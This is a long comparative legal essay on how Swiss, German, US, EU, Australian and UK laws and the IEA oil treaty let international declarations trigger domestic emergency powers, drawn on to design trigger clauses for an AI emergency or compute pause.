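The strongest and mildest Swiss powers don't depend on the WHO. The one-sentence article on extraordinary situations does not mention it. Doctors, hospitals and laboratories must report certain diseases whether or not there is an emergency. The Hugging Face case suggested that AI companies should have a permanent reporting duty of this kind.

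The Act is also relevant to the concern that a foreign body's finding lacks democratic backing. Opponents forced a referendum on it, and 60% of those who voted in September 2013 approved it, including the WHO route. The result is only weak evidence that the Swiss were content with the reference to the WHO, because they were voting on the whole statute and the campaign was largely about vaccination.

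### Germany

The Bundestag's *Infektionsschutzgesetz* (2000), Germany's Infection Protection Act, had no national emergency status until Covid-19. In March 2020 the government proposed one, the "epidemic situation of national significance". Its draft, the *Entwurf Gesetz zum Schutz der Bevoelkerung*, would have had the government declare such a situation, and required it to withdraw the declaration if either chamber of parliament demanded it. The Bundestag, the elected lower chamber, instead kept the decision for itself. It passed the law on 25 March and declared the situation the same day.

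The March version contained no criteria, so the Bundestag could find an epidemic situation whenever it thought one existed. Lawyers criticised this, so an amendment of 18 November 2020 added a definition to section 5(1). The definition requires a serious danger to public health throughout Germany, either because the WHO has declared a PHEIC and a dangerous disease threatens to enter the country, or because a dangerous disease is spreading, or threatens to spread, quickly across several of the sixteen federal states.

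A WHO declaration therefore activates emergency powers in Germany only if there is also a threat of importation and a majority vote in the Bundestag. The Bundestag may decline to vote even if the other conditions are met. This is the strictest domestic confirmation requirement among the laws described here.

The German reference also serves a different purpose from the Swiss one. The Bundestag already had the power to declare an epidemic situation, and the WHO criterion helped define when it could. An AI law could likewise use an international declaration to stop a government from inventing an emergency. The German limit is loose, because a disease spreading fast within the country is sufficient without a WHO declaration.

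Once the Bundestag makes its finding, the health ministry may issue orders to secure medicines, protective equipment, laboratory tests and staff, largely without the consent of the federal states' chamber. The November 2020 amendment also tied the main Covid-19 restrictions, such as closures and limits on gatherings, to the finding. Since a March 2021 change, the finding lapses after three months unless the Bundestag renews it.

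### The United States

On paper, the American rule gives the WHO more influence than either European law. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, may detain people to stop diseases that the president has listed by executive order from spreading between states. The CDC may detain an infected person who is not yet contagious only if the disease would be likely to cause a "public health emergency" once it spread to others.

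In January 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the CDC, defined that phrase in a regulation, 42 CFR 70.1. The definition has five alternatives, which the Oklahoma Attorney General's *Petition for Rulemaking* quotes in full. A disease event qualifies if the CDC's director determines that it does or if the HHS secretary declares an emergency. It also qualifies if a country notifies the WHO of it as a possible PHEIC, or if the Director-General determines that it is a PHEIC or issues temporary or standing recommendations about it.

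Swiss law requires a domestic risk, but none of these three alternatives does. The notification alternative doesn't require a WHO finding either, so the American definition is met when a foreign government reports an outbreak that may qualify as an international emergency. A comparable AI clause would treat one state's incident report as an international emergency, which would give every state a reason to stop reporting incidents.

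A PHEIC is one way to meet the American definition of a public health emergency. Because of the long-running polio PHEIC, polio met that definition on every day of the rule's first eight years. This had no effect, mainly because polio is not on the president's list of diseases that justify detention.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Opinion and Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2023) accepted that the WHO alone could bring about a public health emergency under the rule's definition, but added that HHS and the CDC would still choose whether to issue quarantine orders. In early 2020 HHS quarantined about 1,000 people whom it had brought home from Wuhan or from the cruise ship Diamond Princess, and another 2,000 from the Grand Princess. The government told the court that it had never declared an emergency based solely on the parts of the definition that refer to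 the WHO, and the states suing it produced no evidence that it had.

HHS defended the references to the WHO as a way to tell the public what the department might consider. That is a weak reason to put them in a legal definition, because an agency can say that it considers WHO decisions without making such a decision enough to meet the definition.

### The European Union and Australia

Under a 2006 regulation, the EU may grant a conditional marketing authorisation, a faster, provisional approval based on less complete data, to medicines that respond to a public health threat recognised by either the WHO or the EU. In such an emergency, the company may also submit incomplete laboratory and manufacturing data, though regulators still judge each product.

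This clause is closer to an automatic trigger than the Swiss, German or American ones, but it has caused far less controversy. One likely reason is that it relaxes a rule for companies that want to move faster and doesn't compel anyone to do anything. An AI declaration could do something similar with little resistance, for instance by letting competing developers exchange security information that competition law might otherwise stop them from sharing.

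The clause probably mattered less than it seems, even for Covid-19 vaccines. The first Covid-19 vaccine to receive conditional authorisation in the EU, in December 2020, would have qualified without the clause because it was meant to prevent a life-threatening disease.

Australia's Biosecurity Act of 2015 gives the WHO a role only after Australia has declared its own emergency. The Governor-General declares a human biosecurity emergency if the health minister is satisfied that a disease poses a severe and immediate threat, or is already causing harm, on a nationally significant scale. During the emergency, the minister may impose requirements for several purposes, including carrying out a WHO recommendation about the disease. An AI law could work the same way, with ministers deciding whether there is an emergency and an international body's advice widening the measures they may then take.

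### What governments did after 30 January 2020

Covid-19 is the best test of these clauses because every government faced the same declaration on the same day. The table shows when five governments activated their main national health or civil emergency status. It includes Italy, whose civil protection law does not require a PHEIC.

| Country | Role of a PHEIC in the law at the time | Status activated | Days after the PHEIC | Status ended |
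|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | None | State of emergency, 31 January 2020 | 1 | 31 March 2022 |
| United States | None for this status | Public health emergency, 31 January 2020 | 1 | 11 May 2023 |
| Switzerland | One of two routes, if there is a risk to Switzerland | Special situation, 28 February 2020 | 29 | 31 March 2022 |
| Australia | None for the declaration itself | Human biosecurity emergency, 18 March 2020 | 48 | 17 April 2022 |
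| Germany | None until November 2020 | Epidemic situation, 25 March 2020 | 55 | 25 November 2021 |

Italy and the United States, the two fastest governments to declare emergencies, did so under laws that a WHO declaration does not trigger. Italy's cabinet cited the PHEIC in its resolution of 31 January, but it was not required to, and doctors in Rome had confirmed the country's first two cases the evening before. The HHS secretary declared the American emergency under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, which lets the secretary decide whether an emergency exists.

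Switzerland, the only one of the five with a WHO route to its main status, acted 29 days after the WHO declaration. The Federal Council banned events with more than 1,000 people three days after the country confirmed its first case on 25 February, so the timing seems to have depended on the Council's view of the risk at home. The ordinance cited the power to order measures for the population, but not the route by which the special situation had arisen. By late February the Council could plausibly have used either route, so the WHO declaration may have made no legal difference.

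On 16 March, 46 days after the PHEIC declaration, the Federal Council moved to the extraordinary situation and closed most shops and restaurants. It did so without referring to the WHO.

The numbers of days aren't fully comparable, because the statuses give governments different powers. According to *Public Health Emergency Declaration*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, a section 319 declaration gives access to emergency funds and makes certain staffing and support measures possible. The Swiss special situation authorises business closures, which a section 319 declaration does not, and a government will hesitate longer over that. Similarly, in an AI emergency, a government would hesitate longer over compute pauses than over reporting duties.

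Governments could also use other powers in the meantime. The American entry ban on travellers from China was based on immigration law, and Australia imposed a similar ban from 1 February, well before it declared a biosecurity emergency. German states closed schools in mid-March under a general clause of the Infection Protection Act, before the Bundestag had created the new status. Germany had confirmed its first case on 27 January, so a lack of local infections cannot explain its 55-day delay.

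It's hard to draw firm conclusions from five countries, but the table is some evidence against the idea that referring to an international declaration makes a government act quickly. If the legislature leaves the decision to a cabinet and sets no deadline, the cabinet will probably act when it would have acted anyway. A trigger clause would probably save time only if it required the minister to confirm or refuse within, say, 48 hours, and none of these laws sets such a deadline.

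Four of the five countries ended their emergency before the WHO ended the PHEIC on 5 May 2023, with Germany doing so almost a year and a half before the WHO. The United States ended its emergency six days after the WHO. Brazil's Covid-19 law instead tied the emergency's duration to the WHO's declaration, which creates other problems.

### Mpox and the Ebola emergency of 2026

Switzerland recorded more than 500 mpox cases in 2022 and Germany well over 3,000, but neither government activated its national emergency status during the mpox emergencies that WHO declared in 2022 and 2024. Mpox spread mostly through close contact, a vaccine existed, and the ordinary health authorities were coping.

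The United States declared a public health emergency over mpox on 4 August 2022, 12 days after the WHO, when it had more than 6,600 cases. The HHS secretary again made his own finding. He let the declaration lapse at the end of January 2023, while the PHEIC continued until May. In 2024, with the more severe strain largely confined to Africa, HHS made no new declaration.

The mpox and polio emergencies are the best argument for domestic confirmation. If a WHO declaration had automatically triggered the Swiss special situation, mpox would have kept it in force for about 22 months in total, and polio would have kept it in force continuously since the Act took effect in January 2016. The Federal Council would not have had to use its powers, but they would have been available without any further justification, which is what critics of standby powers fear.

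The 2026 Ebola emergency appears at first to be a case in which the trigger worked. On 17 May, the WHO declared a PHEIC over an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, but found that it was not a pandemic emergency, according to WAM's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo, Uganda a global public health emergency* (2026). Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026) reports that, as of 16 May, there were eight laboratory-confirmed and 246 suspected cases in the Congolese province of Ituri, and two confirmed cases in Uganda's capital. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola with no approved vaccine.

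The next day, CDC's *Notice of Order Under Sections 362 and 365 of the Public Health* (2026) barred most foreign nationals from entering the United States for 30 days if they had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days. The legal basis was the agency's own finding that a disease abroad created a serious danger of its introduction into the country. The regulation behind that finding, 42 CFR 71.40, sets its own test of danger, which does not include a PHEIC. The CDC could therefore have issued the order a week earlier, or even if the WHO had refused to declare an emergency.

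The order also went against the WHO's advice. Business Today reports that the WHO warned against border closures and travel restrictions because they could push people towards informal crossings that are harder to monitor. The order also covered travellers from South Sudan, which had no confirmed cases.

A few days later, CDC's *Control of Communicable Diseases; Foreign Quarantine* (2026), an interim rule effective from 22 May, allowed the agency to also bar permanent residents, whom the existing regulation had exempted. The rule mentions the PHEIC as background and dates it to 18 May. KFF's *New Ebola Quarantine Rule Bars Entry of Noncitizens, Including Green Card Holders* (2026), from an American health policy organisation, contrasts the rule with the Covid-19 border restrictions, which mainly affected undocumented migrants and asylum seekers at land borders.

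According to CDC's *Suspending the Right to Introduce Certain Persons* (2026), the agency continued the entry ban each month from June to October, most recently on 11 October for another 30 days. The interim rule was due to expire on 27 November unless the government extended it.

Neither Switzerland nor Germany appears to have activated its national status over Ebola in 2026. The declaration may still have influenced the American decision politically, because a travel ban is easier to defend the day after a global emergency is declared. An AI declaration could have the same effect on governments with no trigger clause. They would choose their own measures, possibly ones the declaring body had advised against.

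### Attempts to change or remove the references

The American reference to WHO declarations provoked the strongest reaction, although the government had made little use of it. Members of the public objected to it before HHS adopted the rule. The department replied that it would continue to make its own decisions, and kept the wording.

On 18 July 2022 the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Oklahoma's, petitioned HHS to delete the three WHO alternatives. They argued that Congress had never authorised the department to hand such a decision to an international body, and noted that when Congress approved WHO membership in 1948, it declared that the WHO's constitution did not commit the United States to enact any particular legislation. They also argued that the WHO had proved untrustworthy over Covid-19 by declaring the emergency late and repeating Chinese claims. Finally, they argued that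 if HHS always decided for itself, as it had assured, it did not need the WHO alternatives.

This last argument seems to me the most persuasive of the three, because it holds whatever one thinks of the WHO.

The CDC director and the HHS secretary could still have declared an emergency over any disease that worried them. The argument about trust is weaker. The WHO's delay in January 2020 was a matter of days. Distrust of its timing is a reason not to wait for it, but the rule never required waiting.

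Ballotpedia's *States sue HHS to overturn public health emergency rule* reports that the Biden administration denied the petition in October 2022 and that Texas and Oklahoma sued on 18 January 2023. The Texas court dismissed the case on 18 August 2023 because the states had not shown a concrete injury. It expressly did not decide whether the definitions were lawful, and the states could sue again. The need to show a concrete injury makes an unused standby power hard to challenge in an American court, so its lawfulness may stay uncertain until an emergency. Developers facing a compute pause would have a much more concrete injury and would presumably sue within hours.

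The Trump administration's objections went beyond the quarantine rule when it rejected the amended health regulations in July 2025. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) claimed that the amendments would let the WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. The Swiss Federal Office of Public Health denies that the WHO can prescribe measures to any country. Each government was defending its own decision, but the text of the amendments supports the Swiss reading.

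The United States left the WHO in January 2026. Leaving did not in itself change the definition in 42 CFR 70.1, which refers to decisions of the WHO's Director-General and does not depend on American membership. Those decisions could therefore still count in American quarantine law. Four months after the withdrawal, the CDC still cited the WHO's declaration in the background to its Ebola rule.

Switzerland accepted the amended regulations with a reservation about the new provision on countering misinformation and disinformation. The reservation does not affect the procedure for declaring emergencies. When it approved the amendments, the Swiss government stressed that each country decides how to meet its obligations.

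In August 2025 the Federal Council also sent parliament a bill to revise the Epidemics Act. The health office's assurance that a PHEIC has no automatic effect covers only the current Act, so the effect under the revised Act will depend on the wording of the new Article 6. Removing the WHO route would require the Federal Council to show that the ordinary authorities could not cope before taking over, even if the disease had not yet reached Switzerland. Treating a PHEIC as one factor in a general assessment of risk would restrict the Council much less and would probably answer most of the objections about sovereignty.

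The EU has reduced its dependence on the WHO. Under a 2013 decision, the European Commission could recognise a public health emergency only while the WHO had not declared one. A 2022 regulation, passed in light of Covid-19, lets the Commission recognise an emergency at EU level whether or not the WHO has done so. The Commission is expected to share its analysis with the WHO beforehand.

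## Sanctions, defence and energy laws that respond to international decisions

Some laws on sanctions, defence and oil tie a country to an international decision more closely than health laws do. British law freezes a person's assets as soon as a UN committee names that person. The German constitution lets the government apply certain emergency laws because of an alliance decision, without a prior vote in parliament. A 1974 oil treaty requires its members to cut consumption once supplies fall by a set percentage, unless they vote not to.

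### UN asset freezes

The UN Security Council can order all member states to freeze the assets of people and organisations it names. Its list for al-Qaida and Islamic State dates back to a 1999 resolution. A committee of the Council's fifteen members keeps the list and decides by consensus, so it normally adds a proposed name if no member objects within ten working days.

A UN order to freeze assets binds states, but not banks directly. Until 2017, the UK mostly waited for the EU to turn each listing into law that banks had to obey. Kingsley Napley (2017), a London law firm, put the reported average delay at four weeks, long enough for a listed person to empty an account. International best practice was 48 hours.

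Parliament closed the gap with the *Policing and Crime Act 2017*, which treated new names differently from new sanctions regimes. The Treasury could link a UN resolution to the EU regulation that implemented it. According to the *Explanatory Note* to the linking regulations, anyone the UN then named under that resolution was treated as already on the EU's list. The freeze began when the UN listed the name, without a minister having to sign anything. It ended when the EU added the name itself and the ordinary law took over, or after 30 days if the EU had not acted.

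If the Security Council created a new sanctions regime, the Treasury had to decide whether to act. It could make temporary regulations lasting up to 30 days from the resolution and extend them once, to 60 days. Either House of Parliament could annul them.

An AI law could make the same distinction. Restrictions that parliament had already designed could apply automatically to a newly named model, while any new kind of restriction would need a minister's decision and parliament's scrutiny.

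The 2017 Act also reversed the usual order of confirmation. Under the Swiss and German health laws, measures follow a national authority's decision, whereas under the 2017 Act the freeze came first and lapsed if the EU did not follow. This removed the delay that domestic confirmation causes, but it allowed up to 30 days of coercion that nobody at home or in Brussels had approved. The government considered this a minor drawback. It prepared no impact assessment for the linking regulations because it foresaw no impact on private firms, which was fair, since banks would have had to freeze the same accounts a few weeks later anyway. A compute pause, however, would affect private firms.

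In practice, the UK Treasury's sanctions office (OFSI) publicised UN listings within one business day, and often on the same day, according to *UK secures highest rating for financial sanctions* (2018), a blog post by the office's head. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against terrorist financing, gave the UK its top rating for this work, but FATF (2018) wanted minor improvements in how quickly the UK communicated new names.

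Any automatic trigger can bring a law into force before the people who must obey it have heard about it. The 2017 Act dealt with this by allowing fines only if a firm knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking the rules. A data centre operator that kept a training run going for an hour after an AI declaration would need similar protection.

#### The 2018 Act

Brexit removed the EU half of this arrangement. Ministers could not rely on a 1946 statute instead, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2010 that it did not allow open-ended freezes. Parliament therefore passed the *Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018*. Regulations that carry out a UN freeze must now cover everyone "for the time being named" by the UN, and they may refer to the UN's list as it changes. According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 Explanatory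 Notes*, ministers need not copy the list into British law.

One sentence of *The ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida (United Nations Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* (2019) is enough to make each person currently on the UN's al-Qaida and Islamic State list subject to the freeze. The freeze came into force on 31 December 2020. The temporary provisions of the *Policing and Crime Act 2017*, including the 30-day limit, left the statute book in May 2021. A UN listing now has effect in the UK for as long as the UN maintains it.

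A person listed by the UN has few ways to stop the asset freeze from within Britain. They can ask the minister to use "best endeavours" to persuade the UN to remove their name, but the minister may decline. They can then ask a court to review the refusal, but can get damages only for negligence or bad faith. Ministers can issue licences that allow exceptions, for instance for food, rent, legal fees or human safety. A firm cannot be sued for breaking a contract if it reasonably believes the regulations require it to. An AI law would need both the licences and the protection from lawsuits, because a hospital may depend on a model and a cloud company will have promised computing time to its customers.

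Removing a name depends on other governments, so a country can be required to keep sanctions on someone its own ministers are meeting. Ahmed al-Sharaa had been on the UN sanctions list since 2013 as the leader of al-Qaida's Syrian affiliate. He became Syria's interim president in January 2025, and the British foreign secretary visited him in Damascus that July. Until the Security Council removed his name on 6 November 2025, British law still required banks to freeze any assets he had.

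Britain can tolerate this partly because it is a permanent member of the Security Council and can object to any new name. Australia accepts much the same arrangement without that safeguard. Under its Charter of the United Nations Act 1945 and regulations of 2008, an al-Qaida listing by the UN committee takes effect in Australia without any decision by an Australian minister. Australia is rarely a member of the Council, so it usually has no vote on the listings it enforces. The 1945 Act does limit the commitment, because regulations that implement a Security Council decision lapse when that decision no longer binds Australia.

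### Article 80a(3) of the German Basic Law

Germany has laws, inactive in peacetime, that let the government ration goods, direct transport and keep people in essential jobs to prepare for war. Article 80a of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, sets out when the government may apply them before an attack on Germany. Parliament added the article in 1968.

Normally the decision belongs to the Bundestag. It can declare a "state of tension" with two-thirds of the votes cast. Parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, describes this as a heightened international conflict that is increasingly likely to lead to an armed attack on Germany. The Bundestag can also approve the use of particular laws without declaring a state of tension, in most cases by a simple majority. The next stage, a state of defence, needs two-thirds of the votes cast, a majority of all members and the consent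 of the Bundesrat, the federal states' chamber, according to a 2025 paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste.

Paragraph 3 of Article 80a lets the government apply the dormant laws without the advance vote, on the basis of a decision that an international body takes under an alliance treaty, provided the federal government consented to that decision. In practice the body would be NATO's North Atlantic Council. The government must lift the measures if a majority of the Bundestag's members later demands it.

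An alliance decision makes these powers much easier to start and a little harder to end. On the normal route, just over a third of those voting in the Bundestag can prevent a state of tension. If the government uses the alliance route, its opponents need 316 of the current 630 members to end the measures. German governments usually command a majority in the Bundestag, so some of the government's own supporters would have to join them. This required majority is also slightly higher than for measures that the Bundestag authorised itself, which it can end by a majority of the votes cast.

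The clause requires a decision by an alliance body but sets no standard for the emergency that the decision must respond to. The safeguards are political. The North Atlantic Council acts by consensus, so Germany can block any decision, and the Bundestag can end the measures.

No German government appears to have used the clause. When NATO invoked its mutual defence commitment after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany contributed forces with the Bundestag's approval but did not activate the dormant laws. The clause is therefore evidence that a cautious constitution can accommodate an international trigger, but it doesn't tell us whether such a trigger works.

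Its most useful idea for an AI law is to count the government's vote in the international body as domestic confirmation, which avoids the delay of a further step at home. One disadvantage is that the government consents in a diplomatic meeting, where the public may learn little about its reasons. Another is that the idea only works for states with a seat in the body. For example, Germany would have no vote if the United States and China declared an AI emergency together.

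### The oil treaty of 1974

After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, a group of industrial countries signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program and founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) to run it. Members must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. The agreement's emergency measures are triggered when the members as a group lose, or can reasonably expect to lose, at least 7% of their normal oil supply. Each member must then cut its consumption by 7%, draw on its stocks and share oil with the others. If the loss reaches 12%, the required cut rises to 10%. A single member that loses more than 7% of its own supply can also claim oil from the rest.

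The procedure leaves governments little room to delay:

1. The IEA's staff must make a finding when the threshold is reached or in prospect.
2. A committee of the members meets within 48 hours to check the data and reports within another 48 hours.
3. The Governing Board, on which every member sits, meets within 48 hours of that report.
4. The emergency measures are confirmed unless the Board decides otherwise, by a special weighted majority, within a further 48 hours. Members then have 15 days to carry them out.

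The process takes at most eight days from finding to confirmation and 23 days to full effect. The fourth step is the most interesting because a divided Board activates the measures, whereas in most international bodies a divided vote means nothing happens.

National laws give members the powers they need to keep these promises. In the United States, the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 lets the president sell oil from the national reserve if a severe supply interruption or the country's obligations under the programme require it. The president may also make oil companies share supplies internationally, but must send Congress a finding to do so. The Act protects companies that cooperate under the programme from antitrust suits. Britain's Energy Act 1976 gives ministers reserve powers over the production, supply and use of fuel, which they may activate to meet the programme's obligations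 or because of a fuel emergency at home. They activated the powers on the domestic ground in September 2000, when protesters blockaded fuel depots.

A 2009 EU directive has a real trigger clause. If the IEA's Governing Board decides to release oil stocks, a member state may use its emergency stocks to comply and need only notify the European Commission. In other supply crises, it generally has to wait for the Commission's authorisation. As with the EU's rule on medicines in a WHO emergency, the international decision removes an obstacle for those who want to act.

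Members have never fully carried out the emergency measures tied to the 7% trigger. The trigger's weakness became clear in 1979, when the Iranian revolution reduced overall supply by less than the threshold, yet oil prices more than doubled because buyers panicked and hoarded. The members responded in 1984 by agreeing on a looser system, in which the Board can coordinate stock releases at any level of disruption if the governments agree. All collective releases since then have used this system.

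The IEA's largest coordinated release of emergency oil stocks came in 2026. A war in the Middle East that began on 28 February impeded oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, according to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine. The IEA's executive director convened an extraordinary meeting of the members on 10 March. The next day, the IEA announced that all 32 had agreed to release 400 million barrels, more than twice the previous record of 182.7 million, set in 2022. Members had more than 1.2 billion barrels in emergency stocks, and companies held another 600 million under government obligation.

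Each government then made its own decision. Mishra (2026), in *IEA nations to release 400mbbl of oil amid Middle East crisis*, reported that President Trump authorised the Department of Energy to release 172 million barrels. Germany, Austria and Japan announced their own releases, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By 15 March, members had pledged about 412 million barrels, based on regional figures from the IEA (2026). News On AIR's *IEA to release emergency oil reserves to stabilise global prices* (2026) quoted the agency as saying that Asian and Pacific members would start releasing oil at once, but European and American members would not start until the end of the month.

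The IEA called this the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market, so the loss may well have exceeded 7%. The governments still chose to decide unanimously instead of using the automatic procedure, and they did so eleven days after the war began and one day after they met. An automatic trigger saves no time when all members agree, and here they had reason to agree because they all wanted lower prices and the release compelled almost nobody. For most of the 117 million barrels from companies' obligatory stocks, governments only had to let firms sell oil they had previously been required to keep. Nobody has tested whether members would obey an order to cut consumption by 7%, which is the part of the treaty that resembles a compute pause.

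### How an AI declaration compares

| | UN asset freeze in the UK | Article 80a(3) | Oil treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A name on the UN's list | An alliance decision with the government's consent | A loss of 7% or 12% of supply |
| Time until domestic effect | None since 2017; about four weeks before | As soon as the government applies the laws | Up to 23 days after the finding |
| Who can end it | The UN; a British minister can only ask | A majority of the Bundestag's members | The Governing Board |
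| Use so far | Routine | Apparently none | Never in full; six agreed stock releases |

The British rule is the only one shown to save time, and it does so only after the listing, which follows the committee's ten working days. An AI law that copied it would still have to wait for the declaring body. The oil treaty sets deadlines and provides that emergency measures activate if its Board is divided. These provisions would help more if states put them into the agreement that sets up the declaring body. States that fear a false alarm would resist the divided-Board rule, and they would have a stronger case than oil importers, since a mistaken compute pause could cost far more than a mistaken sale of oil.

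The measures are easiest to reverse in the German case, at least on paper. Ending an AI measure would be fairly simple technically, because operators can save the state of a training run and resume it later. But companies would not get back the lost weeks or the customers who had left during an access restriction. That argues for giving a domestic authority the power to end a pause. Otherwise, as the al-Sharaa case shows, a government may have to keep enforcing a measure it no longer thinks makes sense until other states agree to end it.

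The precision of sanctions lists is the hardest feature to copy. A bank can search its records for a name, and an AI declaration could include a similar list if it identified the dangerous model or the data centre running it. Such a list would suit an access restriction well, but investigators must first know the source. In the Hugging Face case, they identified it only four days after the attack became public. A general compute pause for a danger shared by several developers' models could not rely on names in the same way and would need to define the runs it covers.

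A numerical threshold would allow national powers to activate automatically, but states have not agreed on what to measure. Oil shortages can be measured in barrels, while dangerous capabilities have no common unit. Even a well-defined threshold can miss a crisis, as the oil treaty's members found in 1979, when the shortage did not reach the percentage they had set. In 1984 they added a way for governments to act together below the threshold, and an AI agreement with a capability threshold would probably need the same. Without an agreed measure, an AI declaration would be closest to an alliance decision under Article 80a(3) of Germany's Basic Law, a political judgement whose legitimacy depends on who made it and how easily parliament can undo its effects.

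Binding international obligations and regular reporting also support these laws, and both are missing for AI. UN listings and the oil treaty bind states under international law, so a legislature that gives them automatic effect is carrying out an obligation its country has already accepted. An international AI declaration would not bind states unless a treaty said so, and opponents of a trigger clause could fairly ask why parliament should give it automatic effect. The oil treaty's 7% threshold is usable only because members must regularly report their consumption, imports and stocks to the IEA, even outside crises. An AI body without such reports would have no data to compare with its threshold when it needed to decide.

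## Constitutional limits on letting an international body activate domestic powers

A legislature may lack the constitutional power to give an international AI declaration automatic effect. In most democracies only the legislature can make statutes, and some courts will strike down a law that delegates this power to someone else.

Two sample clauses illustrate the problem. Both name a body created by treaty and cover training runs above a size fixed in the statute.

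- The automatic clause: once the body declares an AI emergency, operators must halt all such runs for 30 days.
- The confirmation clause: operators must do the same, but only if the president or the responsible minister finds within 48 hours that the emergency endangers the country.

### Facts and rules

Laws often depend on events that the legislature does not control. A relief law may pay farmers when rainfall drops below a certain level, but the legislature still made the law. A decision by an outside body can also be the triggering event. Under the automatic clause, parliament has chosen the measure, the companies and the duration, and the international body decides only when the measure starts.

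If the clause instead obliged operators to follow any measures the body prescribes, Parliament would have voted for a rule without knowing its content, and the body would be legislating.

Real clauses can fall somewhere in between. An emergency is less of a plain fact than rainfall, because declaring one requires a judgement about danger on which experts may differ. The international body also decides whom the law binds if the statute covers "the models named in the declaration", and for how long if the statute keeps the pause in force until the declaration ends.

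### Contingent legislation in the United States

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and courts infer that Congress may not delegate it. This rule is called the nondelegation doctrine. It has never stopped Congress from passing contingent legislation, meaning statutes whose rules apply only once someone finds that a certain event has happened.

The first case, *The Brig Aurora*, arose from the Napoleonic Wars, when Britain and France were both seizing neutral American ships. In 1810 Congress provided that if either country stopped violating American neutrality and the president proclaimed it, an expired trade ban would revive against the other unless that country also stopped within three months. France announced that it was repealing its decrees, and President Madison issued the proclamation in November. The government then seized the Aurora's cargo, which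 had come from Liverpool. The cargo's owner argued that Congress had given a presidential proclamation the force of law. In 1813 the Supreme Court rejected this argument, seeing no reason why Congress could not revive a statute conditionally as well as outright.

The law in that case depended on a decision by a foreign government, which makes the case the oldest American precedent for the kind of clause discussed here. It is also a warning, because France kept seizing American ships after Madison certified that it had changed its policy.

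In *Field v. Clark* (1892) the condition was looser. The Tariff Act of 1890 let sugar, coffee, tea and hides enter free of duty. If the president considered a supplier's own duties on American goods "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", he had to suspend free entry, and the duties already set in the Act then applied. The Court held that he was only determining whether the event that triggered Congress's decision had occurred. Two justices objected that deciding what is unreasonable is a policy choice. A finding that an AI emergency exists is open to the same objection.

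*J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928) went further, because the president also set the rate. He could raise or lower a duty by up to half to equalise production costs at home and abroad, and he had raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. The Court upheld the statute and set the test that still applies, under which Congress may leave discretion to others if it lays down an "intelligible principle" to guide them.

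In all three cases, the foreign event triggered the American rule only after a president acted, a step the automatic clause would remove. The clause's best support is probably the Lacey Act, which bans importing wildlife taken in violation of foreign law, including foreign law made after Congress passed the Act. In *United States v. Rioseco* (1988), a federal appeals court rejected the argument that this let foreign governments legislate for Americans. But the Act covers imports, which Congress has always had more freedom to regulate than what people do with their own property at home.

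The *Harvard Law Review* comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the nondelegation doctrine only twice, both times in 1935. In one of those cases, *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, Congress had let the president ban interstate shipments of oil pumped in excess of state quotas, but had not told him when he should. The Court objected to the missing guidance, not to the quotas. A confirmation clause that let the president confirm or refuse an international declaration for any reason would have the same gap.

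### Later decisions by the parties to a treaty

The most relevant American ruling on international bodies is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It concerned the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. The treaty banned the pesticide methyl bromide in developed countries from 2005, except for uses its parties agreed were critical. In 2004 the parties approved 8,942 tonnes for the United States, of which up to 7,659 could come from new production and imports, and said each country should take its existing stocks into account.

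The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed the full 7,659 tonnes without subtracting the stocks, which seem to have been at least as large as the allowance. An environmental group sued, arguing that the parties' conditions bound the agency because the Clean Air Act let it grant exemptions only if they were consistent with the Protocol.

The judges held that the parties' decisions were not law that a federal court could enforce. Otherwise, they reasoned, Congress would have either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. They read the statute as doing neither, which let them avoid ruling on whether Congress could. They gave the example of an imaginary treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, and said that if the three governments later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour,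 nobody would think that American law had changed.

The ruling may leave more room for trigger clauses than it appears to. The court said that later agreements are not the law of the land "without congressional action", and a trigger clause is congressional action, whereas the speed limit example has no statute behind it. Judge Edwards, who concurred, stressed that the holding was narrow because the parties had merely agreed to agree on exemptions and nothing in the Protocol made the results binding in domestic courts. The post *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) on the international law blog Opinio Juris questioned whether such decisions are really only political commitments.

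Congress had referred to the treaty in two ways. Its definition of the Protocol included "adjustments" that the parties might adopt later without a new ratification, which meant the definition could change with the treaty. But when it ordered the phase-out of methyl bromide, it tied the agency to the treaty's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998, so that later changes could not make American law stricter. The court did not have to decide whether the first kind of reference was valid, because both sides agreed that the 2004 decisions were not adjustments.

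Edwards also left open whether an international tribunal's judgment binds American courts if the United States has promised to obey it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not by itself bind American courts, and that the president could not make it binding on his own. Congress could have made it binding by statute. Ratifying an AI treaty would therefore probably not be enough to start a compute pause in the United States, unless the treaty plainly had direct domestic force.

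### The Supreme Court on delegation and emergencies since 2025

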